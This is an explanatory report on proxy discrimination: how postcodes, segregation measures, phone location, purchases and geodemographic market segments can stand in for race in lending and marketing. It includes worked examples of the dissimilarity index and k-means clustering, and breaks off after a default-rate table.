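# Proxy discrimination by neighbourhood and peer similarity: how segmentation can stand in for race

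## Redlining, protected attributes and proxies

Proxy discrimination is unequal treatment based on a stand-in for a protected attribute. A firm may sort people by something apparently neutral, such as their address, and in doing so also divide them by race. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives a hypothetical example. A bank trains a model on twenty years of loan records, which don't include skin colour, to predict which applicants will fail to repay. The model associates one postcode with frequent defaults, and the bank starts refusing people who live there. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, the refusals fall mostly on one group.

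Suppose a bank refuses credit to everyone in one postcode. If 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply, and 500 of the Black applicants and 50 of the white applicants live there, the bank turns away half of the Black applicants but only 5% of the white applicants, without asking anyone's race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) explains that in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations forbid creditors to discriminate by race and, except for mortgages, generally bar them from collecting an applicant's race.

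A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, that the law forbids firms to use in certain decisions. A proxy is a variable, here the postcode, that carries information about a protected attribute and can substitute for it in a decision. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, including through a proxy chosen for that purpose. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the intent. European lawyers call this indirect discrimination.

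Proxy discrimination has rival definitions. This report follows Prince and Schwarcz (2020), *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, in using the term for a neutral-looking rule that is useful to its user at least partly because it tracks a protected attribute. This is narrower than disparate impact. The bank's postcode rule has a disparate impact, but whether it is proxy discrimination depends on why the postcode predicts default.

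### Redlining

The neighbourhood is the best-known proxy of this kind. Redlining means denying a service to whole neighbourhoods, or offering them a worse one, because of who lives there. The name refers to the red areas on American housing maps of the 1930s.

The federal government entered the home mortgage market during the Depression with two agencies. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), founded in 1933, bought over a million troubled mortgages in three years and refinanced them on easier terms. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), founded in 1934, insured loans made by private lenders, who in return had to offer lower interest rates and longer terms.

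From 1935 the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) surveyed more than 200 cities. Its staff consulted local real estate professionals, graded neighbourhoods from A to D and coloured the D areas red. *The HOLC Maps* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023) compared the maps with census records for nine of the ten largest cities and found that over 95 percent of Black homeowners lived in red areas.

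The Federal Housing Administration's 1938 *Underwriting Manual* required valuers to check whether "incompatible racial and social groups" lived near a property and predict whether they would move in. To count as stable, a neighbourhood's homes had to "continue to be occupied by the same social and racial classes". Valuers were to rate a location higher if a ravine or fast road kept such groups out, and lower if its school had many pupils of another race. For new subdivisions, the manual recommended deed restrictions that reserved each property for one race.

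To find out how far the two agencies acted on such views, Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, reconstructed the pattern of lending from over 16,000 loans in the county land records of three cities. They used land records because the FHA had destroyed its own records of where it insured loans. They identified race by finding the borrowers in the census, which worked for 61 to 78 percent of loans, depending on the city and the agency.

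| City | Black share of homeowners, 1930 | Black share of HOLC borrowers | FHA-insured loans found | FHA-insured loans traced to Black borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 4% | about 10% | 3,540 | 25 |
| Peoria | 1.5% | 1.3% | 556 | 0 |
| Greensboro | 22.9% | 21.5% | 238 | 1 |

The gap between the agencies is far too wide for the unmatched loans to explain. Even the Baltimore exceptions were consistent with the FHA's manual. Eleven of the 25 loans went to Morgan Park, a well-off, suburban-style neighbourhood beside a Black college. Morgan Park's deeds allowed only Black residents, so it was segregated and looked likely to stay that way, as the FHA wanted.

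Historians now dispute whether the HOLC maps themselves guided lenders for decades, as the historian Kenneth Jackson argued after finding them in the National Archives. But the HOLC had made about 90 percent of its loans before it began mapping, and Fishback and colleagues found that in all three cities the FHA avoided the same districts before the maps existed as after. They also found little sign that private lenders ever saw the maps. A policy brief on the same research, the Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022), concludes that the FHA's lines probably mattered far more than the HOLC's.

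The maps may still have had effects in other ways. The Metropole's *Pair HOLC Maps with FHA Maps to Tell a More Complete Story* (2023) reports that the HOLC's parent body, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, held mapping workshops with several hundred institutions and distributed instructions for drawing similar maps. By this account, the method spread even if the HOLC's own maps were not circulated.

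*The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, by Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, compared neighbourhoods on either side of the mapped boundaries and found that a worse grade led to lower home ownership, lower house values and more segregation in later decades. But the two sides already differed before the maps were drawn. In 1930, at least five years before the first map, house prices were 9 percent lower just across the boundary in areas later graded D than in those later graded C, according to the 2023 study by Fishback and colleagues. Aaronson and his co-authors tried to avoid this problem by concentrating on boundaries without such earlier differences.

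The HOLC mapped only cities of more than 40,000 people, so Hynsjö and Perdoni (2024), in *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination*, trained an algorithm on its maps to predict how it would have graded smaller cities. The algorithm reproduced the grades of over 90 percent of the neighbourhoods they had held back for testing. They then compared the areas the HOLC had graded red with the areas in smaller cities that the algorithm graded red. By 1940, property values in the HOLC's red areas had fallen relative to those in the comparison areas, and the loss lasted until the early 1980s. They found no effect in present-day cities.

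This is probably the best evidence that the maps themselves did some harm, though it doesn't show how the information reached lenders. The evidence that the FHA excluded Black neighbourhoods is stronger, since the exclusion can be seen in the loans.

A generation later, Congress banned racial discrimination in the sale, rental and financing of homes through the Fair Housing Act of 1968. It passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and extended it to race in 1976. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 required lenders to disclose where they made loans. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 addressed neighbourhoods directly. As Krimmel (2017) describes it, the act requires federal agencies to evaluate whether insured banks offer adequate credit in all the neighbourhoods where they are chartered.

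### Redundant encoding

When the law forbids the use of race, deleting the race column is often not enough, because race can still be recovered from other columns. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) was an early paper to explain the problem. Its running example comes from a newspaper report on x+1, a tracking network that used people's browsing, location and shopping to place them in one of 66 groups. Capital One then used a visitor's group to choose which credit card to show them. Such groups can differ by race even if race is not one of the inputs.

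A single item can reveal a protected attribute, as a first name on a résumé can reveal gender. In other cases it takes a combination of items, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives a person's browsing history as an example. Data about other people can also reveal the attribute. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites a 2009 study that predicted whether male Facebook users were gay from the share of their friends who said they were gay.

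A variable can be harmful even if its overall correlation with race is weak. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper by a researcher at the lending company Upstart, describes a yes-or-no variable that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for some of its members. Suppose 30 of 1,000 Black applicants have a "yes" and none of 1,000 white applicants do. The variable is a poor predictor of race across all 2,000 applicants, but everyone with a "yes" is Black, and a sufficiently flexible model can single out those 30 people.

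Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also pick up such cues. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports a loan-pricing experiment that replaced the direct mention of race with an indirect cue, such as the applicant's university. The cue activated the same internal layers that explicit mentions of race had activated. Redundant encoding would lead us to expect this result, though the evidence is coarse because one layer handles many things at once.

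Zuiderveen Borgesius, following the scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, points out that deleting the proxies as well can make predictions worse for everyone, because a variable that reveals group membership may also be relevant to the decision. Prince and Schwarcz add that a model without the obvious proxies will tend to use less obvious ones.

### Chosen, found or merely correlated

A variable that can reveal race does not always do race's work in a decision. People often run together three quite different situations.

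In the classic case, a firm chooses the proxy on purpose. Prince and Schwarcz describe how, after mid-century laws forbade banks and insurers to discriminate by race, many instead refused to serve mainly Black areas and publicly gave other reasons. Insurance textbooks of the 1950s had warned underwriters to establish an applicant's race or ethnicity. Choosing customers by neighbourhood let a firm keep acting on race without recording it, which is disparate treatment.

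A model trained only to predict accurately can also learn a proxy for race without anyone choosing it. A variable can also correlate with race but predict the outcome independently of race. These two cases look alike from the outside. The invented default rates below are for two districts, Riverside, where 75 percent of borrowers are Black, and Hillcrest, where 25 percent are. The rest are white.

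| | Black borrowers | White borrowers | All borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proxy found unaided** | | | |
| Riverside | 12% | 4% | 10% |
| Hillcrest | 12% | 4% | 6% |
| **Mere correlation** | | | |
| Riverside | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Hillcrest | 6% | 6% | 6% |

In the upper half of the table, the district does not affect anyone's risk. Black borrowers default more often in both districts, perhaps because they have less family money to fall back on, and the district predicts default only because it indicates who is likely to be Black. A white resident of Riverside is therefore judged riskier than they are because of their neighbours. In the lower half, something about Riverside itself, such as the closure of its main employer, has hurt everyone there equally. A bank without data on race sees only the last column, which is identical in the two cases. It would refuse the same people in both,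 with the same disparate impact, even though the rule owes its usefulness to tracking race only in the upper half.

A variable can be a proxy for one attribute and merely correlate with another. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model sets higher prices for members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, inherited mutations that raise the risk of certain cancers. Members are more likely than other people to have a family history of these cancers. Membership is therefore a proxy for genetic information. It would probably stop predicting claims if the insurer knew each applicant's genes, but it would still predict them if the insurer knew each applicant's race. The higher price falls mainly on Black customers, but the variable's usefulness does not come from its correlation with race.

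Prince and Schwarcz argue that proxy discrimination by AI is virtually inevitable wherever the law forbids the use of a trait with predictive value that no permitted data can capture. They base this on how such models work, not on a count of cases. Genes easily meet the condition because they cause the disease, but race may not. If Black borrowers in the example default more often only because they have smaller savings, a lender that records savings no longer gains anything from knowing race, or the postcode that stands in for it. Prince and Schwarcz accept this, and expect the risk to be lowest where a forbidden trait stands in for something that firms could measure directly.

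### Race and income

Differences in savings and income make redlining hard to study. Poor neighbourhoods and Black neighbourhoods overlap, so a rule aimed at either affects both. The definition of redlining that Dwork and colleagues use includes both residents of colour and poor residents. On the HOLC maps, nearly all Black homeowners in the large cities lived in red areas, yet 92 percent of the homeowners in those areas were white.

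In a 2023 study, Fishback and colleagues tried to separate racial bias from economic risk in the HOLC's maps. If map-makers had marked districts red simply for being Black, the red areas should have included some fairly prosperous Black districts alongside poorer white ones. Instead, census data showed that white neighbourhoods within the red areas were better off than Black ones. Most Black families lived deep inside districts that met the HOLC's economic criteria for high risk, and Fishback and colleagues estimate that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20 percent of these families' concentration in red areas.

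That estimate covers only the effect the map-makers added. According to the same paper, segregation and discrimination in work, schooling and housing had already made those districts poor. A study that holds income constant therefore tests whether a rule treats people with the same income differently by race, but does not explain why incomes differ by race.

Whether a racial gap remains among people with equal incomes matters because race is a protected attribute and income generally is not. A lender may reject applicants for earning too little, even if that harms one racial group more, unless the rule violates disparate impact law. But differences in income can't explain a gap between people who earn the same. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives a retail example in which the tutoring company Princeton Review charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online course, depending on the customer's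 area. Customers in areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely to see the higher prices, whatever the income of the area.

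## How much an address reveals about race

A rule based on address can treat two racial groups differently only if they live in different places. If every neighbourhood in a city had the same racial mix, a bank could refuse any set of neighbourhoods and still turn away equal shares of Black and white residents. The largest gap such a rule can create between the two groups' refusal rates equals the standard measure of segregation, so it grows as the city becomes more segregated.

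### The dissimilarity index

That measure is the dissimilarity index, which *The Divergence Index* (2015) calls the most popular measure of residential segregation. It runs from 0, when every area has the same mix, to 1, when no area contains both groups. The formula is

D = ½ Σ |aᵢ/A − bᵢ/B|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the members of each group in area i, and A and B are the two groups' totals for the whole city. Each term compares the share of one group that lives in an area with the share of the other group that lives there. Here is an invented city with four neighbourhoods:

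| Neighbourhood | Black residents | White residents | Share of all Black residents | Share of all white residents | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 200 | 60% | 6.7% | +53.3 |
| 2 | 250 | 400 | 25% | 13.3% | +11.7 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,100 | 10% | 36.7% | −26.7 |
| 4 | 50 | 1,300 | 5% | 43.3% | −38.3 |
| City | 1,000 | 3,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Without their signs, the differences add up to 130 points. Half of that is 65, so D is 0.65. Sociologists usually read D as the share of one group that would have to move for the two groups to be spread in the same way. Here, 650 of the 1,000 Black residents would have to move from neighbourhoods 1 and 2 to neighbourhoods 3 and 4.

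Suppose a bank refuses everyone in neighbourhoods 1 and 2. It turns away 850 Black residents, or 85%, and 600 white residents, or 20%. The gap is 65 percentage points, which equals D and is the largest that any choice of neighbourhoods can give. Refusing only neighbourhood 1 gives a gap of 53 points, and refusing the first three gives 38.

The gap that a rule produces is the sum of the differences for the areas it refuses. Over the whole city the differences add up to zero, because each group's shares add up to 100%. The positive and negative differences therefore have totals of equal size, and D, which is half the sum of all the differences with their signs removed, equals the total of the positive ones. A rule that refuses exactly the areas with positive differences has a gap of D. Any other rule leaves out a positive difference, includes a negative one, or differs only in areas where the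 difference is zero, so it can't produce a larger gap. Refusing the areas with negative differences instead produces a gap of D in the other direction.

The bank can produce a large gap without being good at picking out Black residents. Of the 1,450 people it refuses, 600 (41%) are white. Neighbourhood 2 has more white residents than Black ones, but refusing it still widens the gap because it holds a quarter of the city's Black population and only about an eighth of its white population. The HOLC's red areas were an extreme case, since most of the homeowners there were white.

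D is the upper limit on the gap, and a bank that chooses areas for reasons unrelated to race will usually produce a smaller one. If the bank's applicants are spread differently from the city's residents, the limit is the D calculated for applicants, because they are the people the rule is used on.

### Segregation in American cities

Researchers often multiply the index by 100. In *Metropolitan Segregation*, Logan and Stults (2021) report that the average on that scale for Black and white residents of US metropolitan areas was 79 in the 1960s and 1970s, 77 in 1980 and 55 in 2020. Segregation between Hispanic and white residents stayed near 50 for most of that time and was about 46 in 2020. For Asian and white residents it has been around 40 throughout. In *The Changing Spatial Pattern of Metropolitan Racial Segregation, 1900-2020*, Carlson, Logan and Won find that Black-white segregation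 peaked around 1960 and is now below its 1930 level.

Segregation varies widely between metropolitan areas. Among the 50 with the most Black residents, Newark was the most segregated in 2020, with an index of 76.6. Chicago's index was still 73.8, down from 89.1 in 1980. The decline since 1980 was largest in areas less than 5% Black, where the index fell from 56 to 34. In areas more than 20% Black, it fell by only 2 points in the last decade. Logan and Stults project that, at the present rate, Black-white segregation could fall to the level of the other two groups in about 2050.

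*How Segregation Patterns Affect the Availability of Fair District Plans* (2022) reports the 2020 index for 88 cities of over 250,000 people, excluding their suburbs. The index ranges from 16 to 80, with an average of 45.5. A yes-or-no rule based on neighbourhood could therefore open a gap of up to 16 points among residents of the least segregated city and up to 80 points among residents of the most segregated.

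Even so, an address is often weak evidence of one person's race. Logan and Stults report that the typical Black resident of a metropolitan area lives in a neighbourhood that is 41% Black and 34% white. Someone who guessed that each resident there was Black would be wrong more often than right.

### How much of the separation is due to income

Neighbourhoods differ in price, so some racial separation would arise even if nobody considered race. Suppose half of Black households and a quarter of white households have low incomes, and income alone decides where people live. Even if low-income households and the rest never shared a neighbourhood, the index D would be only 0.25, the difference between the two shares. For income alone to produce the actual average of 0.55, some range of incomes would have to contain, say, 75% of Black households and only 20% of white ones. Black and white incomes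 in the United States are unequal, but they overlap far more than that.

This fits the sociologist John Logan's conclusion from the 2020 census, reported by Brown University (2021), that race, not income, is still the driving factor behind who lives where. Income still plays some part, though. Carlson and colleagues found that differences in occupational standing between Black and white workers were associated with the trends in segregation. The calculation above also leaves out savings, which determine who can put down a deposit on a house and may differ by race more than income does.

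An address can separate Black applicants from white applicants who earn the same, so a postcode still carries information about race after a lender adds income to its model.

### Why smaller areas reveal more

Each American address falls within several areas of different sizes. The smallest census unit is the block, which in a city is often a single street block. Several blocks make a block group, and several block groups make a tract, which typically has around 4,000 residents. ZIP codes, which the postal service draws, are usually larger than tracts.

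A firm that knows each customer's block can copy any rule based on ZIP codes by refusing every block inside the refused ZIP codes, but a firm that knows only the ZIP code can't always do the reverse. So dividing areas into smaller ones never lowers D. It raises D when one of the new areas holds a larger share of one racial group's total population than of the other's, and another new area holds the reverse.

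Suppose a main road runs through neighbourhood 2 of the invented city, with 230 Black and 80 white residents on one side and 20 Black and 320 white residents on the other. A bank that can tell the two sides apart refuses residents of neighbourhood 1 and of the mostly Black side of the road. It still turns away 83% of Black residents, but now only 9% of white residents, and D rises from 0.65 to 0.74. The white share of the people refused drops from 41% to 25%. If the bank's data were too coarse to distinguish neighbourhood 2 from neighbourhood 3, D would fall to 0.53.

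Carlson and colleagues measured how much of real segregation is visible at different geographic scales. They used Theil's H because D can't be neatly divided into segregation between towns and segregation within them. H can be read as the share of uncertainty about whether a resident is Black or white that is removed by knowing where they live. In 2020 it averaged 0.39 for block groups, meaning that knowing a resident's block group removed about 39% of the uncertainty. Nearly half of this came from differences between central cities and their suburbs, or among the suburbs. A firm that knows only a customer's town therefore gets roughly half the racial information that the block group would provide.

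In 1950 the corresponding share was about 6%, because almost all the separation was between neighbourhoods of the same city. Overall segregation has fallen a lot since then, but a town's name now reveals more about race than it did.

To learn that a block is risky, a lender needs a record of loans there, and most blocks will have very few. This puts a practical limit on how small an area a lender can assess separately, and is one reason to pool similar small areas into market segments.

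### What a phone adds

A firm that doesn't have a customer's address can often work it out from their phone's location records. *Mobility patterns are associated with experienced income segregation in large US cities* used such records from 4.5 million devices and inferred each device's home from where it was most often between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

*Estimating experienced racial segregation in US cities using large-scale GPS data* (Athey, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) used small areas as a proxy for race. The researchers had data from over 17 million phones but didn't know the owners' race, so they divided the phones by whether the home square, about 500 feet wide, was majority white. The median phone's home square was 89% white in the majority-white group and 22% white in the other, which made the proxy fairly sharp for their purpose. *7-day patterns in Black-White segregation in 49 metropolitan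 areas* also used census block groups to infer the demographics of phone owners, for 15 million devices.

The places people visit could add to what their addresses reveal about race, but people mix more when they are out than their addresses suggest. Athey and colleagues measured what share of people's exposure to others was to residents of majority-white squares, and compared residents of those squares with everyone else. The difference was 61 percentage points based on home neighbourhoods alone, and 46 based on the places people actually visited. Restaurants, shops and places of entertainment were the most mixed, and churches and schools less so. A supermarket visit is therefore probably a weaker clue to race than a home address, while a church visit may be a stronger one.

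At least one company seems to have inferred people's race from the places they went. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against the data broker Mobilewalla. According to the FTC's *Mobilewalla Complaint*, the company published a report in June 2020 on the race of people who had protested the death of George Floyd. To help determine their race, it looked up which places of worship their phones had been to. An employee explained in an internal email that "African-American churches indicate you are likely black".

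How often such guesses are right is much less clear. *FindYou*, by Riederer, Echikson and colleagues, describes a website that shows people what their location history might reveal. The site averages the racial make-up of the census tracts a person has visited and guesses the largest group, but the paper doesn't test the guesses. An earlier study by Riederer, Zimmeck and colleagues, *I Don’t Have a Photograph, but You Can Have my Footprints*, compared how far Instagram users in New York and Los Angeles travelled in a day. White users' distances differed significantly from those of minority groups in 8 of 18 comparisons, while the minority groups differed from one another in only 1 of 18. These results establish a difference between groups, but they don't show that an individual's race can be guessed from the distance they travel.

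Research on other traits suggests that someone's general pattern of movement is a weak clue to their race. Uğurel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals*, tried to predict age, gender, income and household structure from travel surveys in the Seattle region. Better descriptions of people's trips improved the predictions, but they call the relationships often weak, noisy and dependent on context. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) tested four characteristics using features such as the range and regularity of movement, and found that income was the easiest to recover and the others were only weakly recoverable. Neither study tested race, and their features mostly describe how people travel. The racial make-up of the places they visit may well reveal more. *Deconstructing Mobility Segregation* (2025)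 found that a model of travel in New York predicted flows between areas better once it included racial similarity, so people's destinations would contain information about race beyond what distance explains.

### Guessing race from purchases

Bertrand and Kamenica (2020), in *Coming apart?*, directly measured how well consumer behaviour predicts race. They used an annual American survey that asks households about thousands of products and brands. They trained a combination of three prediction methods on 70% of the respondents and used it to predict whether each of the others was white. The sample contained equal numbers of white and non-white people, so random guessing would be right half the time. The model was right about 79% of the time in 1992 and 87% in 2016.

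These figures can be compared with D, which is the total variation distance (a general measure of how far apart two distributions are) between where two groups live. If the groups are the same size, the best possible accuracy when guessing someone's group from their area is ½ + ½ × D. The US metropolitan average of 0.55 therefore corresponds to about 78% correct guesses from the neighbourhood alone. The comparison is rough, because D here measures how separately Black and white residents live within each metropolitan area, while the survey compares white people with everyone else across the country.

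The formula also works in reverse. If a firm refused everyone the model guessed to be non-white, the gap in refusal rates would be twice the model's accuracy, minus 100 percentage points. The last column below applies this to Bertrand and Kamenica's results for several kinds of information.

| Information used | Earlier accuracy | Accuracy in 2016 | Gap in refusals, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products and brands bought, used or owned | 79% (1992) | 87% | 74 points |
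| Social attitudes | 80% (1976) | 75% | 51 points |
| Name of a baby boy (mother's race, California) | 70% (1976) | 65% | 31 points |
| Name of a baby girl (mother's race, California) | 71% (1976) | 63% | 26 points |

Names alone predict race poorly, so the method known as BISG combines a surname with an address. Purchases predict it well because there are so many of them. Owning a pet or buying baking chocolate was more common among white households, but single answers generally predict much less than the full set. Some of the most predictive products, such as washing machines and air conditioning, may only reflect income. Few firms have as much data on their customers as this survey contains, since a shop records only what it sells.

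Accuracy also depends on the size of the groups. In the four-neighbourhood city, where three quarters of the residents are white, guessing "white" for everyone is right 75% of the time. Guessing "Black" only in neighbourhood 1 raises this to 85%, the highest accuracy possible from neighbourhood alone. A bank could use neighbourhood to refuse 85% of Black residents and 20% of white ones, but an auditor who looked only at the ten-point gain in accuracy might decide that it was a weak proxy.

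## How neighbourhoods are sorted into market segments

Few firms have enough customers in a single neighbourhood to judge it alone, so marketers group similar neighbourhoods together, even if they are at opposite ends of the country. Each group is a geodemographic segment, a category of neighbourhoods or households with similar census and consumer data. A firm that knows a customer's address can look up the segment and treat the customer as a typical member of it.

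Companies that sell such systems rarely publish how they build them, but the method behind the UK's Output Area Classification (OAC) is public. An output area is the smallest area with openly published UK census data, and it usually contains 100 to 200 households. The latest edition, the Geographic Data Service's *Output Area Classification (2021/2)* (2025), sorts the country's output areas into 8 supergroups, which divide into 21 groups and 52 subgroups.

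### Building a classification

The builders first choose variables. Goodwin's *Creating Cutting-Edge Geodemographic Classifications from Scratch in Python* lists the 60 used in the current OAC. Most describe age, households, housing, education and work. Sixteen describe ethnicity and origins: the shares of residents who belong to each of eight ethnic groups, were born in each of four parts of the world, belong to each of two religious categories, have no religion, or speak little English. The OAC therefore uses race openly, though as a characteristic of areas rather than individuals.

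Leaving out the ethnic groups would not remove all this information. Gale, Singleton and colleagues started with 167 candidate variables for the previous edition, as they describe in *Creating the 2011 Area Classification for Output Areas (2011 OAC)*. The share of white British and Irish residents was strongly correlated (above 0.6 or below −0.6) with 13 of the others. Some of those 13 may also describe ethnicity or birthplace, but probably not all. Gale and colleagues add that correlated variables give extra weight to whatever they have in common. Ethnicity may therefore count for more when several overlapping variables describe it.

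The next step puts the variables on a common scale so that population density, which can run into the thousands, doesn't outweigh percentages. The OAC's builders convert counts to percentages, then apply the inverse hyperbolic sine, ln(x + √(x² + 1)), which compresses large values. Finally, they rescale each variable so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1.

The compression makes an area with a modest minority population look quite different from an area with almost none. Before rescaling, the difference between an area where 1% of residents belong to an ethnic group and one where 10% do is 2.1, almost as large as the difference of 2.3 between 10% and 100%.

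An algorithm called k-means then sorts the areas into k clusters. It tries to minimise

W = Σₖ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μₖ‖²

where the inner sum runs over the areas i in cluster k, xᵢ is an area's list of scaled values, and μₖ is the cluster's centre, the average of its members. W is small when every area is close to the centre of its cluster. The algorithm places k centres at random and then alternates between two steps:

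1. Assign each area to the nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the average of the areas assigned to it.

Neither step can increase W, and the algorithm stops when no area changes cluster. Different starting points can lead to different results, so Gale and colleagues ran it 10,000 times and kept the result with the lowest W.

Analysts using k-means must choose the number of clusters themselves. Gale and colleagues tried between five and nine supergroups and settled on eight, and they accept that this choice could be considered arbitrary. They then ran k-means again within each supergroup to create the groups, and within each group to create the subgroups.

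Analysts also have to name and describe the clusters. Traditionally, they compare each cluster's averages with those of the whole region or country and write a short description, known as a pen portrait. Goodwin uses a language model instead, on five clusters of neighbourhoods in and around Liverpool. The model named one "Multicultural Urban Families" and wrote that some ethnic groups lived there at nearly three times the regional rate. But the model based this on scores that Goodwin had calculated from the compressed percentages, so a score nearly three times the average does not mean that a group's share of residents is nearly three times as high. A marketer who read only the portrait would be misled about who lives there.

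Finally, every address receives the code of its area. The code 4b1, for example, denotes the first subgroup of group b in supergroup 4. The Geographic Data Service renamed this subgroup from "Generational Migrants" to "Migrant Families" in January 2025. Everyone living in such an area has this code, whether or not they are migrants.

### An example with race withheld

The OAC includes ethnicity, but k-means can divide a city by race without ethnicity data. Suppose a city has six neighbourhoods, each with 1,000 adults and the same number of households. An analyst knows only how many households in each neighbourhood own their home and how many have at least two cars. The analyst skips the compression step to keep the arithmetic simple.

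| Neighbourhood | Own their home | Two or more cars | Ownership, scaled | Cars, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 30% | 13% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 40% | 9% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| D | 50% | 33% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| E | 65% | 45% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| F | 70% | 37% | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The analyst asks for two clusters, and the random start places the centres on A and B. C, D, E and F are nearer to B, so A is alone in the first cluster. The second centre then moves to the average of the other five neighbourhoods, (0.62, 0.56), and W is 1.06. B and C are now nearer to A's centre, so they switch. The centres move to (0.20, 0.10) and (0.83, 0.83), W falls to 0.23, and no neighbourhood switches again. The analyst names the clusters "Renters" and "Owners".

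Now suppose that A to F have 700, 550, 250, 300, 100 and 100 Black residents respectively, and that everyone else is white. The segments divide the city like this:

| Segment | Black residents | White residents | Share of all Black residents | Share of all white residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters (A, B, C) | 1,500 | 1,500 | 75% | 37.5% |
| Owners (D, E, F) | 500 | 2,500 | 25% | 62.5% |

A lender that refused all "Renters" would turn away Black residents at twice the rate of white residents, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Half of the people it refused would be white.

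The gap would be larger, about 44 points, if the lender refused only A and B, where most of the Black population lives. Pooling neighbourhoods removes some of the racial information in an address. Here, C is three-quarters white but is pooled with A and B because it has few cars and many renters. A segment keeps whatever racial information overlaps with the variables the analyst chose, which could be a lot in American cities, where race, income and housing are closely linked.

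### From neighbourhoods to households

Commercial market segmentation began by classifying areas. According to the US Senate Commerce Committee's *A Review of the Data Broker Industry* (2013), the social scientist Jonathan Robbin created PRIZM (Potential Rating Index for Zip Markets) in 1974 to help firms target direct mail. The system combined ZIP codes with census data and consumer surveys.

Gale and colleagues trace the earliest published work on geodemographics to a study of Liverpool. Wyszomierski, Longley and colleagues (2023) report in *A neighbourhood Output Area Classification from the 2021 and 2022 UK censuses* that researchers have built nationwide classifications after every census since 1971. The two best-known commercial systems in Britain are Acorn and Mosaic. The analytics company CACI developed Acorn, short for A Classification Of Residential Neighbourhoods. Richard Webber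 created Mosaic in association with Experian, which is also a credit bureau.

| System | Producer | What it classifies | Categories at the finest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output Area Classification (2025) | Geographic Data Service | UK output areas | 52 |
| PRIZM Premier (2025) | Claritas | US households | 68 |
| Acorn (2013) | CACI | UK households, postcodes and neighbourhoods | 62 |
| Mosaic UK (2018) | Experian | UK postcodes, households and individuals | 66 |

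The commercial systems have since moved from classifying areas towards classifying households, because companies can now buy much more than census data. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Equifax held about 75,000 kinds of data for its marketing products, including whether someone had bought a particular shampoo in the last six months. Gale and colleagues note that Acorn no longer relies mainly on the census. Online advertisers can build lookalike audiences without using neighbourhoods.

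A household system can put next-door neighbours in different segments, which matters for discrimination. The dissimilarity index for a city's neighbourhoods limits how large a gap a firm can create by choosing among those neighbourhoods, but not how large a gap it can create by also choosing among the households within them. Some of the extra data are also closely related to race. An Experian presentation obtained by the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch (2019) listed personal and family names linked to ethnicity among Mosaic's sources.

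### What the segments are called

Segment names show what their makers think is useful to know about people. The Senate committee's staff examined nine data brokers, companies that collect and resell information about consumers. Prosperous segments had names such as "American Royalty" and "Power Couples". Poorer ones included "Rural and Barely Making It", "Tough Start: Young Single Parents" and "Ethnic Second-City Strugglers". Experian described the members of "Hard Times" as ethnically diverse older singles in inner-city apartments, and called the segment "the poorest lifestyle segment in the nation".

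Five months later the FTC (2014) published its own study of nine brokers. The segments it called potentially sensitive included "Urban Scramble" and "Mobile Mixers", which both contained a high concentration of Latinos and African Americans with low incomes. Neither name indicates race, so a marketer could choose one of these lists without realising they were selecting people partly by race.

Whether a segment harms its members depends on what the buyer does with it. Experian's ChoiceScore, for example, identified people who made little use of banks, among them recent legal immigrants and widows. In its sales material, Experian suggested using the score both to find customers for prepaid and secured cards and to remove from mailing lists people who were unlikely to qualify. The Senate committee's staff did not investigate whether anyone had used the lists harmfully, and Acxiom, Experian and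 Epsilon, three of the largest brokers, refused to identify their customers.

In 2025, PRIZM Premier's 68 segments still included "Multi-Culti Mosaic", "Multi-Culti Families" and "New Melting Pot", names that allude to ethnicity. But Experian has toned down its British names. Big Brother Watch reported in 2019 that Experian had renamed "Asian Heritage" to "Large Family Living" and "Crowded Kaleidoscope" to "City Diversity". Big Brother Watch called the change cosmetic. Renaming a segment doesn't change which households are in it, so a firm or model that uses the segment's code would make the same decisions as before.

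### The ecological fallacy

A segment's average can be badly wrong about an individual member. In the six-neighbourhood city, 30% of households in the "Renters" segment own their homes. A firm that treats them all as renters commits the ecological fallacy, the error of inferring an individual's characteristics from a group average. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, warns that the descriptions in its classification of local authorities may not reflect the characteristics of the entire population.

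Group averages can also give a false picture of how two characteristics are related. Suppose everyone in the city has a loan and the default rates are as follows:

| | Black borrowers | White borrowers | All borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 9% | 11% | 10% |
| Owners | 3% | 4.2% | 4% |
| City | 7.5% | 6.75% | 7% |

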